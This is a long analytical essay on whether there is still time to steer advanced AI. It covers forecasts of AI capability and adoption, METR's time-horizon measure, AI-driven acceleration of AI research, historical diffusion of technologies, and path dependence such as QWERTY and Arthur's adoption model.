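# Whether there is still time to steer advanced AI, and what near-term action would matter

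## What does it mean to say there is still time?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) loosely refers to general-purpose computer systems, most of them built on large language models, that can write, program, do research and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few companies build the most capable systems, and businesses, schools and governments are still working out what to do with them. Steering AI means acting deliberately to change which outcomes it leads to, or how likely they are. Many people who write about AI believe that steering is still possible and that the pace of change makes the next few years decisive.

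Ethan Mollick (2026), who teaches at the Wharton business school, takes this view in *The Shape of the Thing*, a short essay posted on 12 March. AI agents can now take on hours of human work and return useful results in minutes. Agents of this quality arrived in late 2025, and Mollick thinks they show that the technology is heading towards people managing AI systems rather than chatting with them. Yet companies have barely begun to adopt them, and "remarkably little has changed in most organizations". There are no settled rules or role models for using AI at work, in schools or in government. Mollick therefore argues that an organisation that finds a good way to use it sets "a precedent for everyone else", and that the window for shaping the technology "may not last long, but it is here now".

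Mollick's main example is a three-person team at StrongDM, a security software company. People write a plan for a product, coding agents build it, and testing agents try it in a simulated customer environment until the results are good enough. Humans then look at the finished product. Under the team's rules, no human may write or review the code, and each engineer should spend at least $1,000 a day on AI use. Another firm with the same agents could require a person to read every line, so the example shows that organisations have real choices to make. It is weaker support for the claim about precedent, because Mollick gives no evidence that other firms have copied StrongDM or would find it hard to go back if they did.

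Mollick stated his preferred direction more plainly in a November interview with Madison Mills (2026), *Wharton's Mollick*. He called for policy that encourages augmentation, which uses AI to make a person more productive, over automation, which replaces the person in a task. He also said that the focus on human extinction "is stealing all the attention" from harms already on their way, though he added that people should obviously worry about extinction. He said, too, that jobs tend to evolve and that not everything is happening immediately, which is somewhat at odds with the idea that the time to steer AI may soon run out.

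Jim VandeHei, who runs the news company Axios, makes the same claim about government. In the 12 September instalment of a regular column, VandeHei (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, writes that it is "not too late" to control AI and share out its benefits, but that without action the chances of the worst outcomes will explode, "likely early next year". The column has five proposals:

- an all-out alarm, with a special session of Congress and emergency planning by experts and AI executives
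- a governing body that can review AI models and shut down dangerous ones, and that works as fast as the technology moves
- a national standard under which data centres supply a community's energy and share their gains with residents
- talks with China on a framework like the one for nuclear weapons
- a standing working group from government, business, labour and other fields, with actual authority

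The evidence for the deadline is what people who understand AI tell VandeHei in private, which readers cannot check. Ten weeks later, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) was already calling the risks "a today problem, if not a crisis".

### Three premises

Mollick and VandeHei want different things from different people, but their arguments have the same parts:

1. The outcomes that matter are still open.
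2. They are becoming harder to change.
3. Action has to start before anyone knows how fast AI will spread.

Some people reject the idea that outcomes are still open, at least for government. In *America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to*, Peter Laffin (2026) argues that regulating AI takes a shared morality which the United States no longer has, and that the realistic course is to "beat China and pray that catastrophes are small". Even if Laffin is right, his argument applies only to the US government, not to decisions such as a company's hiring or a school's rules on homework. Recent events in Washington also count somewhat against it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* on 4 December that three serious bills on the most advanced AI are before Congress or in draft. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.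 None of these bills is law yet, and many bills fail.

Mollick's own experience raises a different doubt. In *The declining potential for agency with LLMs*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan (2026) quotes him on working with a newer model, which made "hundreds of little choices" that he didn't understand and had no chance to weigh in on. Carrigan thinks Mollick is losing faith in human agency with each generation of models. The two positions are compatible up to a point, because a manager who cannot follow how an agent did a task can still decide whether to give it the task and who answers for the result. But a rule that makes a human responsible provides less control when that person cannot see what happened, so Carrigan's observation narrows what steering can mean inside an organisation.

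The idea that a technology's outcomes get harder to change over time is an old one. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that early events constrain later choices because switching becomes costly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites the internet, where early decisions about protocols and the legal liability of websites still have effects today. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws a similar lesson from internet history and warns that the opportunity to set up good governance "may not remain open indefinitely". This is a much more modest claim than VandeHei's. An opportunity can be closing and still last another fifteen years, and the internet comparison alone doesn't give a date for AI.

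Institutions move slowly, so they need to act before anyone knows how fast AI will advance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Even a law that arrives on time can fail to cover newer ways of improving AI. Some current rules apply to models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power, but developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the model is answering, which such a threshold does not count. Most of the European policy experts polled for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study on the future of AI policy, expected AI to outstrip governments' capacity to regulate it within the next decade and thought this very undesirable.

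### Capability, deployment and transformation

Much of the disagreement about how long people have comes from mixing up different events. Four researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, separate them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, distinguish three stages:

- **Capability.** A system that can do a given thing exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
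- **Deployment.** Widely used products or workflows include that capability, but broad effects on society have yet to appear.
- **Transformation of society.** AI begins to have measurable effects, at a significant scale, on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

Capability here means what a system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Diffusion comes later and is the spread of a technology into everyday use, together with the changes in work and rules that make it useful. Diffusion can be slow. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. It can also be quick, since software needs no new wiring, and Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will take as long as earlier technologies did.

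AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected the stages of AI progress to arrive decades apart. Their median forecast was an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, which requires deployment as well as capability, the median was 2116. These dates deserve little weight because AI has advanced a long way since then, and part of the 69-year gap comes from how the questions were worded. Still, someone who quotes the first date will give very different advice about urgency from someone who quotes the second. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

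Mollick and VandeHei differ in the same way. VandeHei fears new capabilities, above all AI that improves itself and acts unpredictably, which could come early next year, before any office has changed how it works. Mollick is mostly writing about deployment, meaning the habits and rules organisations form as they adopt AI. This distinction removes much of the awkwardness in the interview, because jobs can change gradually while the norms that will govern them become fixed fairly quickly.

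The stages matter for action because different harms begin at different stages. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern from the day it exists, so Sarma and colleagues want security measures to be based on what models can do. They say labour policy can wait for observed effects on jobs and wages, but only if the means to carry it out already exist, because retraining programmes and funding for better unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work. In RAND's 2024 exercises, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined human-level AI and how much time they believed they had.

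### Comparing lead time with the window

Whether there is still time depends on which outcome people want to change and which measure they would use. The window for an outcome is the period in which people can still change it without unacceptable sacrifice. The lead time of a measure is how long it takes to have an effect once started. There is still time for a measure if its lead time is shorter than the window for the outcome it targets.

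A firm might want AI to help its junior analysts instead of replacing them. Managers could write a policy, discuss it with staff and train people in perhaps four months. The firm can still achieve its aim until it has stopped hiring juniors and the seniors who used to teach them have left, which might take two years. These figures are invented, but with similar ones the firm would have time, even if it spent a year undecided.

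A public agency that tests the most capable models and can block the dangerous ones, roughly what VandeHei asked for, would take time to set up. Congress would have to pass a law and provide money. The agency would then have to recruit people who could earn far more at an AI company, and they would have to develop tests that stand up to a legal challenge. If this takes three years, the agency will be too late for models released next year but in good time for those released in 2031. Whether there is still time to set it up therefore depends on which models it is meant to cover.

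Subtracting the lead time from the window gives the latest date the work can start. If the agency's window is four years, the work has to begin within one, and by then nobody may know whether four years was the right figure. The firm, however, can watch for a while, learn from others and then write its policy. The premise about acting early therefore holds for measures with long lead times, which are mostly public ones. A Federal News Network commentary, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), argues that rebuilding expertise inside the US government "must start now".

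Waiting for evidence adds to the total delay. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about AI in robots and other machines, divides the delay in public responses into three lags. The observational lag is how late reports of a change arrive, the institutional lag is how long authorities take to respond, and the distributive lag is how long the adjustment takes for the people affected. Only the last two belong to lead time as defined above, but a government that waits to act until the statistics show job losses has to fit all three into the window. Some measures are quicker. The White House's SI Force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Hiring an auditor falls well short of having a regulator, but it might cover part of the gap while Congress debates.

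International agreements have the longest lead times. After the first use of nuclear weapons in 1945, proposals for controlling them appeared within a year, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty came only in 1968. Armies used chemical weapons on a large scale in 1915; a ban on their use came in 1925 and the full convention in 1993. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) conjectures that the window for AI, from credible evidence of a dangerous capability to its deployment, is shorter than these intervals. The paper acknowledges that the treaty dates are history, while the AI window is a guess about a period that has not yet run. The nuclear case suggests that preparing a proposal takes less time than reaching an agreement.

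Lead times can at least be estimated, since people have founded agencies and signed treaties before. Windows are much harder to estimate, and people who announce one seldom say how anyone would know it had closed. On 31 October 2024, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a statement called *The case for targeted regulation*. It urged governments to act within eighteen months because the window for preventing risks in advance was "closing fast". That period ended in April 2026. Anthropic ideally wanted federal law, with state law as a backstop, but seven months after the deadline Congress still had only bills, though unusually strong ones. The window may have closed in April, or the estimate may have been too short; the statement doesn't settle it because it named no event that would mark the closing.

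It did describe what late action would look like: hurried, badly designed rules that hold back progress and fail to prevent harm. On that reading, the window closes gradually as changing course becomes harder, which is why the definition includes "at acceptable cost". VandeHei's deadline of early next year is only weeks away and has the same gap. To check it, a reader would need to know which outcome becomes harder to change in, say, February, and what observable evidence would show that.

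## How fast is AI improving and spreading, and what sets the speed?

How long people have to steer AI depends partly on how fast it improves and how fast they adopt it, and AI's abilities have grown much faster than its use. In early 2024, the best models had an even chance of completing a programming task that takes a person about four minutes. By April 2026, they had an even chance on one that takes two working days. Over a slightly longer period, the share of American businesses using AI rose from about one in twenty to about one in four, though part of that rise came from a change in the survey question. People who expect a fast scenario, in which AI transforms most work within a few years, tend to extend the trend in abilities, while those who expect a slow scenario, lasting several decades, tend to extend the trend in business use.

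### What AI can do

The programming figures come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It introduced its measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled programmers and security specialists to do a large set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives each task to an AI model six times and fits a curve that relates the model's success to human time. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, the curve has roughly this form:

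p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which p is one half. With b set to 1 for illustration, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of attempts at half-hour tasks and 20% of attempts at eight-hour tasks. In practice, success also depends heavily on the particular task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks near that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

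The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace then picked up. Mollick (2026), in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, counts eight doublings, or about one every four and a half months, between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and April 2026, when the horizon reached 17 hours. He writes that the benchmark then "ran out".

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a notice since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. To find a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time. When a model solves nearly every task in the set, the length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond most of the data, and a small change in the fitted curve can move the estimate by many hours. Mollick's last figure is slightly above the 16-hour limit.

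METR also warns that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work alone. The people METR timed were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, and an experienced employee would often be quicker. The tasks are also tidy, with full instructions and answers that a computer can check. So an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day of somebody's job.

Two outside analyses have tested the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the early doublings less impressive, but not the later ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check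 of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the measurements of how long tasks take humans. Individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's better programmers got the harder tasks, which has not been tested. The estimated rate of improvement is therefore fairly reliable, but a statement such as "AI can do 17 hours of work" is not.

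METR updated its time horizon plot with longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and works best when a computer can check them immediately, as in code and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction.

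Companies' records of their own work show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report, estimates how often coding agents complete researchers' assignments without human help. For assignments that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For four- to eight-hour assignments, it rose from 13% to 35%. Rates varied widely around the average, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

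Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these figures to argue that the famous curves are misleading. Extending METR's trend to September gives 26.7 hours as the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the length at OpenAI, which implies about twelve minutes there. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation for the best model from any company. When Naam compares the same models, the ratio falls to 33. Some office assignments may also be impossible for anyone as written, but that can't fully explain a 33-fold gap. The gap is a good reason not to use METR's horizon to forecast what AI will do in an ordinary workplace. However, in the same OpenAI data, unaided success on two-to-four-hour assignments doubled in seven months, so AI is improving quickly at this work even though it is messier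 than the benchmark.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

METR also investigated whether AI is speeding up AI research. From August to October 2026, a small METR team worked with internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report's main conclusion is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

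Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is based on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. If the index did understate the earlier models, some of Anthropic's apparent speed-up did not happen.

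AI's contribution to this acceleration is less certain. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and it tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current speed-up. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take the explanation largely on trust, though they can roughly check the benchmark trend.

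Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of progress would mean researchers themselves are working far more than twice as fast. Models get better because developers use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total from two units to four, with no extra growth in computing power, would take three units from better methods, three times the old rate. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

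Finding better methods in turn requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally and progress depends on the square root of their product. If computing power for experiments doesn't speed up, labour has to grow by the square of the desired increase, so two to three times faster progress on methods takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises the figure to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, though people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

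Getting only twice the progress from ten times the labour could still lead to very fast growth, since each better model speeds up work on the next. In a second report, from September, OpenAI was more cautious. The company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days. But it expected overall progress to rise more slowly than the amount of code written and experiments run, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

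### How many people use AI, and how much

The spread of AI is harder to summarise because each survey counts something different. Microsoft counts the people who use generative AI, and its report for the second quarter of 2026 covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). IT之家's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news story, reported that about 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI that quarter, roughly a percentage point more than in the previous quarter. At that rate, the share would reach 50% in about eight years, although technologies rarely spread at a constant rate. The average was 28.8% in the global North and 16.2% in the global South, and the gap was growing. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, ranked 21st with 33.0%.

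The US Census Bureau instead asks firms whether they use AI. In September 2023, 3.7% of businesses said they had used it to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, and by late 2025 the figure was about 10%. The Bureau then changed the question to cover any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Most of that jump, in November 2025, came from the change of wording. Under the new wording, the share rose by about two-fifths, from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

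Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the last six surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, against 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50. In February the figure for the large firms was about 30%. In September 2025, a chart of the same survey had suggested that adoption by large companies was falling, so a few months of data are weak evidence of a trend. The series may break again, since the Bureau has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the question to comply with an executive order. Weighting firms by employment gives higher figures, because large firms employ so many people. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* describes a Census paper on the winter of 2025–26 that found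 AI in use at 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted this way.

None of this shows how much work AI is doing, since a business that only asks a chatbot for a slogan counts as a user. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms use AI, a much higher share than in the Census data, perhaps because the firms are larger and the question is broader. But the executives use it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Nine in ten said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. The executives expect it to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three.

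Spending is a better guide to depth of use, because companies pay more when they use AI more heavily. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) estimates that the frontier developers' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of the apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the combined rate would rise even if neither company sped up. Even without any acceleration, revenue is growing far faster than the number of users, which suggests that a minority of customers are using AI much more intensively than before.

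Anthropic's Economic Index classifies how people use Claude. In the September 2025 edition, 77% of business use through Anthropic's programming interface was automation rather than augmentation, compared with about half of use in the consumer app. The figures are old by the standards of this field and cover only Claude, but they suggest that companies delegate more once they build AI into their own software.

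AI has had little visible effect on the economy as a whole so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That is at the low end of the range for the past two years. If AI were already transforming most work, the figure should be higher, unless something is masking the gains.

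### Why diffusion could take decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for a slow scenario in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, and think it may change nearly everything, but only as fast as people and institutions can adapt. They divide the process into four stages: researchers invent better methods, companies turn the methods into products, people adopt the products, and organisations and laws change to make good use of them. They argue that faster invention does little to speed up the other three stages.

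Making a product reliable takes time because a model that does well in tests may do badly in use. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Where mistakes can kill people, users and regulators want evidence from real use, and collecting it takes years however capable the model is. Many people who have tried AI may also use it only a little. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Firms also have to redesign jobs and settle who is liable when something goes wrong, which takes the longest.

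The historical model for that last step is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. In 1900 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not provide about half until around 1920. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s, and David attributes roughly half of that acceleration to the growing use of electric motors.

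The gains from electricity were delayed because factory buildings had been designed for steam power. One large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Owners had to put the machines where the belts could reach, often on several floors. Many firms that bought electric motors at first used them to turn the old shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But tearing down a factory that still earned money made little sense, so the new layout spread mainly as industries grew and built new plants.

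Most firms today use AI roughly as those early firms used motors. A lawyer who drafts a contract with a chatbot and sends it through the same four rounds of approval saves an hour, but the client may wait just as long. The firm could save days by rethinking which approvals it needs, but that is much harder than buying a subscription.

Reorganising work can make productivity look worse at first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe this effect in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose 100 people at a firm make 100 units a day. Five of them stop production work to redesign the process around AI, and output falls to 95. The redesign is a valuable investment, but no statistic counts it, so measured productivity falls by 5%. Two years later the same 100 people make 115 units, and the official figures overstate the improvement because they left out the earlier investment.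 After counting this kind of investment in computers and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that true US productivity was 15.9% above the official measure by the end of 2017.

The J-curve could explain why productivity growth is only 2.1% while AI improves so fast, but so could the simpler idea that AI isn't yet doing much. Weak figures aren't evidence of a coming boom unless there is also evidence that firms are making the hidden investment. Executives who use AI for an hour and a half a week don't seem to be rebuilding their companies, though their engineers may be.

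### Why diffusion could take a few years

The sepsis tool and the electric motor could not help with their own installation, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that future AI agents could. He wrote that firms have to reorganise to get much from a chatbot, but would not have to for a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company as a new employee would, reads its documents, uses its existing software and asks colleagues when it is stuck. Companies know how to take on new staff in weeks. Aschenbrenner thought such agents might arrive before firms had finished adapting to weaker systems, and that the economic effect would then come as a sudden jump.

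This is the main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who treat adaptation as work that people have to do. If AI can do much of that work, the comparison with electricity fails where it matters most. Present systems can do part of it. The agents at OpenAI that complete 46% of two-to-four-hour assignments alone are working on real company code, which is more than a chatbot could do. But they operate inside an AI company, among people who build such agents for a living. METR remarks that its results resemble those of a newcomer without context, which suggests that agents elsewhere lack the unwritten knowledge of how a place works. Agents also cannot change the law on who may sign a prescription.

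Competition could also spread AI, even if reluctant managers don't change their minds. Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use in younger and more productive firms. If AI gives those firms a cost advantage, they will grow at the expense of the others, and the average across firms will change even if no old firm reorganises. New plants helped electricity spread in a similar way, but an entrepreneur who wants to sell AI-run bookkeeping doesn't have to build one. The effect should be strong in software and marketing and weak where newcomers need a licence or expensive equipment, as in banking and hospitals.

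Price is unlikely to slow the spread of AI for long. Mollick calculates that a correct answer on a test of graduate-level science questions used to cost 30 cents in AI use and now costs four hundredths of a cent, a 750-fold drop. He counts 180 models that are now better than GPT-4 was at its release, including 19 that run on a modern smartphone. Large agent projects are still expensive because they use much more AI, but new capabilities tend to become cheap soon.

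In the fastest scenarios, AI also speeds up AI research. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a month-by-month story about a fictional AI company. The company's AI agents make its research on better methods 50% faster in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. In March, an AI that outperforms the company's best programmers raises that to four times as fast. AIs that do research then build better ones, and by the end of 2027 the company has a system far more capable than people at AI research and much else.

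METR's finding puts Anthropic somewhat ahead of that schedule, by several months according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Cotra's arithmetic gives a similar answer, since doubling overall progress requires methods to improve two to three times as fast, and the scenario doesn't reach three times until January. But agreement on one number at one company doesn't confirm the rest of the scenario, and the step from faster programming to AI that makes the important discoveries is still to come.

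AI also spreads unusually easily within AI research. The company that builds the tool is its first user, the staff are enthusiasts, no regulator has to approve each use, and a computer can check many of the results. Hospitals and schools have none of these advantages. *AI 2027* could therefore be right about capability even if most workplaces changed slowly, at least until AI became good enough to do the adapting itself.

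Present data can't settle how soon advanced AI will arrive or how fast it will spread. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same evidence, often disagree widely about when it will arrive. Better definitions remove only some of the disagreement. A quarter of firms use AI lightly, with little effect on productivity, which is consistent with both the early stage of a forty-year diffusion and the period shortly before capable agents arrive. Until such agents arrive, most firms would have little reason to reorganise.

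### How bottlenecks can turn slow change into abrupt change

A simple calculation shows how the same steady improvement can look slow for years and then fast. Suppose a job takes ten hours, and AI makes some of its steps ten times faster while the rest take as long as before. If AI speeds up 60% of the work, those six hours shrink to 36 minutes, but the other four hours remain. The job now takes four hours and 36 minutes, and so is only 2.2 times faster. If AI speeds up 95% of the work, the job takes an hour and 27 minutes and is 6.9 times faster. Computer scientists know the rule as Amdahl's law. If s is the share of the work that AI makes ten times faster, the whole job gets faster by this factor:

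1 / ((1 − s) + s/10)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up tenfold | Time for a ten-hour job | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 h 18 min | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 4 h 36 min | 2.2 times |
| 80% | 2 h 48 min | 3.6 times |
| 90% | 1 h 54 min | 5.3 times |
| 95% | 1 h 27 min | 6.9 times |
| 100% | 1 h | 10 times |

If AI's share of the work rises by ten percentage points a year, the job gets 10% faster during the first year and 90% faster during the tenth, although AI takes over the same amount of additional work in both. Someone who watched only the overall speed would see little change for several years and then a sudden acceleration, even though the share had risen steadily throughout.

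Making AI even faster at the steps it already does would achieve much less. Even if AI did 60% of a ten-hour job instantly, the remaining four hours would limit the whole job to 2.5 times its old speed. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, similarly reasons that faster coding can raise an AI company's output only by a limited amount if the other parts of research are a strict bottleneck. This is one reason the amount of code can rise dramatically while progress increases much less.

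The example simplifies real jobs, so a firm may gain more or less than the table suggests. It may gain more because people do more of a step when it takes less time or money, as when researchers run ten experiments where they used to run one. It may gain less because the share of the work AI does may not keep rising steadily. The remaining steps may be the ones AI does worst, such as judging which idea is worth pursuing, and METR's November results suggest that progress there is much slower than in code. People may keep doing other steps because the law requires it or customers insist. A job that gets stuck at 60% never reaches the steep part of the curve, where going from 80% to 95% nearly doubles the job's speed. National productivity figures average over jobs that stall and jobs that speed up, and they would probably show the speedup only after many firms had already changed how they work.

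## Do early choices shape a technology more than later ones?

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, gave the standard account of why timing matters in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do to society. Once they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now called Collingridge's dilemma. In a passage quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, Collingridge wrote that when a technology is new, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it.

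Widespread use causes both halves of the dilemma. A technology's effects appear only when firms build it into products and people rearrange their lives around them. But as *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out, the same process creates groups with an interest in keeping the technology going. Waiting to learn the effects therefore also means facing some resistance to changing the technology.

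The Collingridge dilemma involves both slow lawmaking and poor foresight. Even a parliament that could pass any law overnight would not have known in 1995 what to forbid on the internet. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem, which is that technology changes faster than law. That description leaves out the lack of foresight.

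### How a small lead becomes a large one

Economists have worked out in more detail why change gets harder, and their best-known example is the typewriter keyboard. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) traces the standard layout to a mechanical fault. In the machine that Christopher Sholes built in 1867, the metal arms that carried the letters jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the keys until the arms jammed less often, and mechanics at Remington finished the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 of these machines. Rival designs that could not jam and had more sensible keyboards soon appeared, but by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

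David's explanation is touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was at first adapted only to Remington's keyboard. A typist's skill was useless without a matching machine, so every office that bought a QWERTY machine made QWERTY lessons more worthwhile, and every trained typist made the machine a better purchase. Economists call this increasing returns. Typists could not easily unlearn their skill, but manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, so manufacturers adopted QWERTY, including those whose machines had never needed it. David calls the result lock-in, the extreme case of path dependence, in which an arrangement is very hard to reverse.

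Brian Arthur turned this kind of story into a model, whose best-known version he published in 1989. In an earlier version, from *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), people arrive one at a time, in random order, to choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, and each technology improves as more people adopt it. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives an example with numbers. At the start, people who prefer A get a value of 10 from A and 8 from B, and these values are reversed for people who prefer B. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value for everyone.

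While A and B are close, people follow their own taste, and the lead goes back and forth by chance. But once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A. From then on, everyone chooses A and its lead keeps growing. With these numbers, one technology takes over after about 440 adoptions on average, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be.

The model also explains why late intervention often fails. Suppose a government wants B to win and pays a subsidy that adds 1 to B's value. If the subsidy starts with the first customer, B's chance of winning rises from one half to about three quarters. If it starts when A is 40 adoptions ahead, it changes nothing, because A is by then worth 2 more than B even to people who like B best. The subsidy needed also grows with every sale. Arthur therefore advises a government with a clear favourite to support it from the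 outset, though he admits it may be hard to know which technology will turn out better.

David compares the process to drawing balls from an urn. Put one red ball and one blue ball in an urn, draw one at random, and return it with another ball of the same colour. Then keep going. Each draw makes its own colour more likely next time. If r of the n balls are red, the next round adds a red ball with probability r/n, so the expected share of red after that round is:

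(r + r/n) / (n + 1) = r/n

The expected share of red balls always equals their share at the start. With one ball of each colour, it is 50%, and adding one red ball then raises it to 67%. If there are already fifty of each colour, adding one red ball raises it only to 50.5%.

| Balls of each colour in the urn | Expected final share of red after adding one red ball | Extra red balls needed to reach 67% |
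|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 1 |
| 5 | 54.5% | 5 |
| 50 | 50.5% | 50 |

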